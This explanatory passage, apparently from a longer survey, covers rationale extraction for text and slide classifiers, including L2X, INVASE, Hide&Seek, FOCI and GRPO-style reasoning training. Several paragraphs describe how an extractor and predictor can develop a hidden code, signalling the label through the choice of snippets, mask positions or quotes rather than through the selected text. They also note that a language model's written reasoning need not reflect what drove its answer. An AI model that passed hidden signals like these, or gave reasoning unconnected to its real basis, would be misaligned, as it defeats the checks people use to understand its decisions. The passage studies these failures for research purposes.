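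The researchers also looked at 20 random reviews and found that noise usually led to longer, more continuous snippets. In one negative review, the version without noise selected mostly isolated words, while the version with noise selected a more readable passage about the lack of humor. But that passage also included part of the previous sentence, about the film's running time, which was not very relevant. This is the same compromise as in the 23-word snippet about the cloudy beer.

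Noise can also make the extractor leave out common words that belong to the evidence. In a review that calls a film perfectly cast, it skipped "film". Omitting "film" does little harm, but "not" is also common and usually has a low TF-IDF score. If the program often replaces "not" during training, the predictor may learn to give it less weight. A reader would then see "not enough humor" while the predictor responded mainly to "humor".

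## Can the method explain a classifier that is already trained, or a large language model?

Researchers can train an extractor to explain an existing classifier by basing its reward on the classifier's output instead of the true label. The main difficulty is that an ordinary classifier was trained on complete texts and may respond strangely to a few isolated words. The same reward could be used with a large language model. But language models trained on answer labels usually write free-form reasoning, which doesn't make the answer depend only on words selected from the input.

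### What changes when the classifier is fixed

Suppose a classifier labels a negative beer review as positive. An extractor trained on true labels would look for complaints in the review, but to explain the mistake, it has to find the words that made the classifier label the review positive.

The training target is therefore m(y | x), the probability that the fixed classifier gives each label y after reading the full text x. If q(y | r) is the prediction from the rationale r, the cross-entropy loss becomes

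−Σ m(y | x) · log q(y | r)

where the sum runs over the labels. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.50 when the prediction from the rationale is also 80%, and 0.93 when it is 99%. The extractor should therefore select words that reproduce the classifier's doubts as well as its decision. Training needs no labeled texts, because the classifier provides the targets.

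The prediction q can come from the fixed classifier itself. Because its response to a given snippet never changes, the classifier can't learn a secret code with the extractor, and the two networks can't become interlocked. But an extractor that tries many snippets may find some that get extreme responses only because they are unlike any complete text, as Hase and colleagues found with random search.

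Another option is to train a second network to imitate the classifier from snippets alone. Its training makes snippets familiar input, but it may respond to evidence that the original classifier ignores. If it is trained together with the extractor, the two can also develop a code in which the choice of snippet signals the classifier's prediction, even when the snippet's text doesn't support it.

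Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review*, trained a separate model to find relevant passages, without reinforcement learning. Lawyers had marked whole documents as relevant to a legal request, but not the passages that made them relevant. The researchers scored overlapping passages with the document classifier, then trained the new model on high-scoring passages from relevant documents and random passages from the others. A second version repeated this with passages half as long each time. On data from three legal cases, both versions found relevant passages better than the document classifier did. This helps a lawyer find the passage to read, but the new model's scores don't explain why the document classifier made its decisions.

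### The fewest words whose removal changes the decision

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, kept the classifier fixed and used policy gradient to decide which words to delete. Their goal is the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the classifier's label:

minimize |D| such that label(x without D) ≠ label(x)

Here the classifier reads the complement, and the deleted words serve as the explanation. For each word, the extractor receives the vector that the classifier computed at that position and outputs a probability of deleting it. The reward is

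R = (1/|D|) · [1 if the label changes, otherwise 0] − γ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

where zᵢ is 1 for a deleted word. The last term discourages scattered deletions within a sentence, much like the 2016 penalty for switches. Another network estimates the expected reward for each text and serves as the baseline.

Without the last term, the reward is 0.5 if the extractor changes the label by deleting two words, and 0.05 if it needs twenty. The extractor gets nothing for lowering the probability of the original label from 90% to 55% if the label stays the same. Few deletions change the label early in training, so the extractor has little to learn from. Deleting nothing gives a reward of exactly 0, which is higher than the reward for deleting scattered words without changing the label.

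Li and colleagues tested the method on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. The reviews average 120 words and have separate ratings from 1 to 5 for value, rooms, service and location. For each aspect, they chose 50,000 reviews whose rating for that aspect differed most from the others. They used the method to explain two classifiers, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and a memory network with attention.

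As evidence, Li and colleagues show sample reviews with the deleted words highlighted. The extractor had to delete more words to change the recurrent network's label than to change the memory network's, and for the recurrent network it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects of the hotel. Li and colleagues conclude that the memory network is the better classifier.

The deletions may have revealed a flaw in the recurrent network, which was a weak classifier. It chose the right rating for rooms only 29.8% of the time, compared with 41.1% for a linear classifier using words and word pairs. However, the samples don't show how often the extractor found the smallest possible set. A change from four stars to five also counts as much as a change from one to five, so a successful deletion may have changed the classifier's prediction only slightly.

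Deletion can also reveal words that misled a classifier. In a simpler test without reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues deleted single words from movie review sentences and looked for cases where the prediction improved. Deleting "bonehead" improved the prediction for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. If the classifier already gets such a sentence right, an extractor that looks only for words supporting the prediction would not identify "bonehead" as a problem.

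### Enough to keep the decision, or enough to change it

The words that are enough to keep a decision can differ from those whose removal would change it. Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" because it contains two phrases of praise, "gorgeous color" and "lovely head", and would answer "negative" if it saw neither. The way the classifier combines the phrases determines whether one is enough to keep the decision and whether removing just one would change it.

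| Rule for answering "positive" | Smallest selection that keeps the decision | Smallest deletion that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Either phrase is enough | One phrase | Both phrases |
| Both phrases are necessary | Both phrases | One phrase |

Under the first rule, an extractor trained to keep the decision can leave out one of the phrases, so the reader doesn't learn that there was a second reason for the decision. Under the second rule, an extractor trained to change the decision can leave out a phrase that was as necessary as the one it deleted.

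Which explanation is more useful depends on the reader's question. Someone checking whether a decision has adequate support needs enough of the text to produce the same decision. An applicant who wants to know what would have changed a rejection needs the smallest change that reverses it, although deleting a sentence from an application doesn't change the facts it describes.

### Ten words from a movie review

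Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which selects words that are enough to keep the decision. It trains an extractor together with a second network that predicts the fixed classifier's output from a chosen number of words, k. The two networks maximize

E[Σ m(y | x) · log q(y | r)]

which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss above. Chen and colleagues derived this as a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected words and the classifier's response, leaving out a constant. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) gives an equivalent description, in which the program draws labels from the fixed classifier and trains the other two networks on them as if they were real labels.

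Chen and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax instead of policy gradient in L2X because they expected it to be less noisy. During training, the program makes k soft choices of one word each and gives every word its highest value across these choices. Two choices can fall on the same word, so the selection may contain fewer than k words. After training, the program selects the k words with the highest scores.

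Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain a classifier that was 90% accurate on IMDB movie reviews, which average 231 words. L2X selected ten words from each review. When the classifier received only these words, with zeros in place of the rest, it gave the same label as it did for the full review over 90% of the time. Crowd workers who saw the ten words agreed with the classifier's label 84.4% of the time. This rate excludes reviews that the workers judged neutral from the ten words, so the rate over all 500 reviews in the test would be lower.

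L2X selected one sentence per review for another classifier. The classifier's label stayed the same in about 84% of cases, and people agreed with that label in 77.4%.

Running the original classifier on the selected words is a useful check because that classifier never trained with the extractor. A code shared only by the extractor and the second network would not have produced agreement of over 90%. But ten words of praise could pass this check regardless of what the original decision depended on, as could the single word "nice" in the book holder review.

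*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X implicitly trains a substitute model to match the original classifier. The selected words have their intended information-theoretic meaning only if the classifier gives correct probabilities for full texts and the substitute does so for partial ones. If the substitute has learned poorly, L2X may leave out words that were important to the classifier.

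Once trained, L2X is faster than methods such as LIME because it needs only a single pass through the extractor for each text, while they run the classifier thousands of times. Training takes extra time, but L2X still saves time overall when there are many texts to explain.

### A baseline for every text

L2X selects the same number of words from every text, even if one word is enough in some and twenty are necessary in others. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) addressed this with *INVASE*, which learns how many inputs to select. Like the 2016 method, it decides on each input independently and trains the extractor by policy gradient. The cost of a mask z is

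cost(z) = −log q(y | r, z) + log b(y | x) + λ Σ zᵢ

Here q is the predictor's probability for the correct label, and b is the probability from a baseline network that reads the full input. The extractor's penalty therefore increases with the accuracy lost by hiding inputs, and by λ for every input it selects.

On an easy review, the baseline network might give the correct label a probability of 90% and the predictor might give it 80%. Their losses are then 0.11 and 0.22, and the difference is 0.12 when calculated before rounding. On a difficult review, with probabilities of 55% and 50%, the losses are 0.60 and 0.69, and the difference is 0.10. Without the baseline, the selection from the difficult review would look about three times as bad, although hiding words raised the loss slightly less there. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) describes the baseline network as a way to reduce variance.

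The formula uses the true label y, so INVASE explains how inputs relate to labels in the data. To explain a fixed classifier, one could replace the true label with the classifier's output and use the classifier as the baseline network. Averaged over labels, the first two terms would then equal the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the classifier's prediction and the predictor's.

INVASE also gives the mask directly to the predictor, so the selector can easily encode the label in its choice of positions, as the handwritten-digit test by Jethani and colleagues suggested.

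Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe INVASE as slow to train and replace its policy gradient with a differentiable method. For each input xᵢ, their extractor outputs a value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives a mixture of the real value and a random one:

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ

The program draws x̂ᵢ from the values that this input takes elsewhere in the data. If it replaced hidden inputs with zeros, the predictor could learn what a zero in a certain position means. A random value is harder to use as a signal because it looks like ordinary data.

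Ellinson and colleagues also start training with almost no length penalty and raise it with the square of the elapsed time, so it is a quarter of its final value halfway through training. The low initial penalty lets the predictor learn from nearly complete inputs before the extractor has to hide most of them.

In reported experiments on artificial data, credit records, images and gene measurements, the method outperformed earlier ones and showed no sign of hidden signals, even with highly correlated inputs. Text may be harder because a random replacement word usually doesn't fit the words around it. A predictor that recognizes such misfits could tell which words the program replaced and read a code from their positions.

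### When a few tiles are enough

In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied fixed classifiers for microscope slides of tissue. These classifiers divide a slide into many small tiles, compute a vector for each and combine the vectors into one decision. The researchers added a small extractor that selects tiles and left the classifier unchanged. When they instead trained both together, a standard measure of the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 15 points within two passes over the data.

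Their method, FOCI, combines the two goals from the earlier example. If f is the fixed classifier and y the slide's label, a good selection should satisfy

f(y | selected tiles) ≥ τ

f(y | remaining tiles) ≤ β

The first condition is that the selected tiles support the label with high confidence, and the second is that the remaining tiles no longer support it. FOCI trains the extractor to meet both conditions by backpropagating through the fixed classifier, without reinforcement learning. Small additional penalties keep the selected tiles few and close together on the slide.

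The label y is the slide's true label, so on a misclassified slide the extractor looks for tiles that support the correct label instead of the one the classifier predicted. For one classifier, Jung and colleagues repeated the evaluation with the predicted label, though training still used the true labels, and found the same general pattern.

To see how few tiles are enough, they reveal tiles one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. They count how many the classifier needs to choose the correct label with at least 90% confidence. They then compare FOCI's ranking with one taken from the classifier itself, such as its attention weights:

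headroom = (tiles with the classifier's ranking − tiles with FOCI's ranking) / tiles with the classifier's ranking

If FOCI lowers the count from 20 tiles to 10, the headroom is +0.5. If it raises the count from 1 to 3, the headroom is −2, although three tiles are still very few. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Classifier | How it combines tiles | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Prostate cancer |
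|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | Transformer | +0.56 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| ACMIL | Several attention branches | +0.71 | +0.34 | +0.35 |
| ABMIL | Attention | +0.43 | −1.91 | −0.32 |
| CLAM-SB | Attention | +0.25 | −2.54 | +0.02 |
| AttriMIL | Scores for each tile | +0.33 | −0.93 | −0.34 |
| ASMIL | Selects tiles itself | −2.06 | +0.19 | −1.44 |
| MHIM-MIL | Trains on difficult tiles | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.18 |

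TransMIL and ACMIL were the only classifiers for which FOCI shortened the selection on all three datasets. For ABMIL and CLAM-SB on breast cancer, the classifier's own ranking already needed only about 1.1 tiles, which left almost no room for improvement. The negative values there mean that FOCI's ranking was worse than the classifier's own, not that small selections were insufficient. A classifier's accuracy on complete slides didn't predict how much room there was to shorten its selection.

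TransMIL doesn't rank tiles itself, so the researchers derived a substitute ranking from its internal vectors. Part of FOCI's 32% to 56% reduction may therefore be due to a poor substitute. The number of tiles needed also varies greatly between slides. Of two lung cancer examples, one needed a single tile and the other 103.

Another test gave TransMIL only 32 tiles from each slide and measured AUC, the probability that it ranks a random slide of one class above a random slide of the other.

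| Input | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles | 0.974 | 0.907 | 0.989 |
| 32 random tiles | 0.969 | 0.881 | 0.931 |
| 32 tiles selected by FOCI | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.945 |

Random tiles did slightly better than FOCI's on lung cancer and almost as well on breast cancer. Signs of the disease are probably spread over so much of the tissue that almost any 32 tiles contain some. A small selection that preserves the prediction is therefore weak evidence of a good extractor unless random selections of the same size do much worse.

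Jung and colleagues say only that the selected tiles are enough for the classifier. They did not test whether the tiles would be enough for a pathologist to make a diagnosis.

### Large language models

The fixed classifier can be a language model. Policy gradient would work even with a commercial model that returns only its answers, but training would be expensive. With 10,000 texts, four masks per text and ten passes over the data, it would require 400,000 calls to the model.

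A language model can also do the extracting. *Breaking Free from MMI* compares its small extractor, trained separately for each dataset, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports comparable results overall, with the small extractor sometimes doing better. This shows that a small model can compete when it has thousands of labeled examples for the exact task. But Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than the best language models of 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well those would do. The paper also claims that language models are poor at extractive tasks, but the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and have the same limitation.

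The paper also suggests using small extractors to prepare training data for large models. Training only on the selected text would require less memory and might keep the large model from learning biases in the rest of the text. Avoiding those biases depends on the extractor leaving out the misleading text, which extractors trained on correlated labels often fail to do.

### Reasoning trained from answer labels

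Language models are often trained by reinforcement learning from labels too, but usually to write reasoning before they answer. A widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several pieces of reasoning for the same question, each followed by an answer, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes reasoning that scored above the mean more probable. As in rationale extraction, nobody has to provide the right explanation.

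Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, compared GRPO with a method that trains the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers after its reasoning. The score for probabilities u when the correct answer is y is

J(u, y) = 2u_y − Σ uₖ²

where u_y is the probability of the correct answer and the sum covers all the answers. Suppose the information available makes "positive" correct 70% of the time. A model that samples its answers gets the highest average GRPO reward, 0.7, by always answering "positive". Under the other score, complete certainty earns an average of 0.4, while a probability of 70% earns 0.58. The score therefore rewards a model for expressing its actual uncertainty. The squared error in the 2016 beer experiments has the same property.

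Gao and colleagues also score the answer separately after each piece of reasoning, instead of averaging the probabilities first. The 2016 objective does the same for different rationales for the same review.

They tested four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Compared with GRPO, their method made the models more accurate and better at recognizing which answers were likely to be wrong. If up to 20% of accepted answers are allowed to be wrong and the cutoff for accepting an answer is ideal, the share of questions the models could answer rose by 12.3 to 38.2 percentage points. When the models had to check a proposed solution, their confidence sometimes became more informative while overall accuracy fell.

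These results concern the quality of the answers and their probabilities. They don't show that the reasoning explains the answer, because the model can still use the whole question. In symbols, a reasoning model and a rationale model predict from different inputs:

reasoning model: p(y | x, r)

rationale model: p(y | r), where r contains only words from x

A reasoning model could write about the beer's color but base its rating on the review's overall verdict, which it can still read. In a rationale model, the predictor can't use the verdict unless the extractor selects it, though the verdict may still affect what the extractor selects.

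A language model's written reasoning would not be equivalent to an extracted rationale even if we hid the question from the model after it wrote the reasoning. The reasoning can include claims that aren't in the review, or state "five stars", whereas an extractor can pass on only words that the reviewer wrote.

A language model could be held to the same rule. It would quote phrases from the review, a program would reject any quote that doesn't match the text exactly, and a separate predictor would receive only the accepted quotes. GRPO could then train the language model using labels alone, rewarding it when the predictor is correct and the quotes are short. This would be the 2016 method with a much larger extractor. Gao and colleagues did not impose this restriction in their experiments. The restriction also would not prevent the language model from encoding the label in its choice of quotes.
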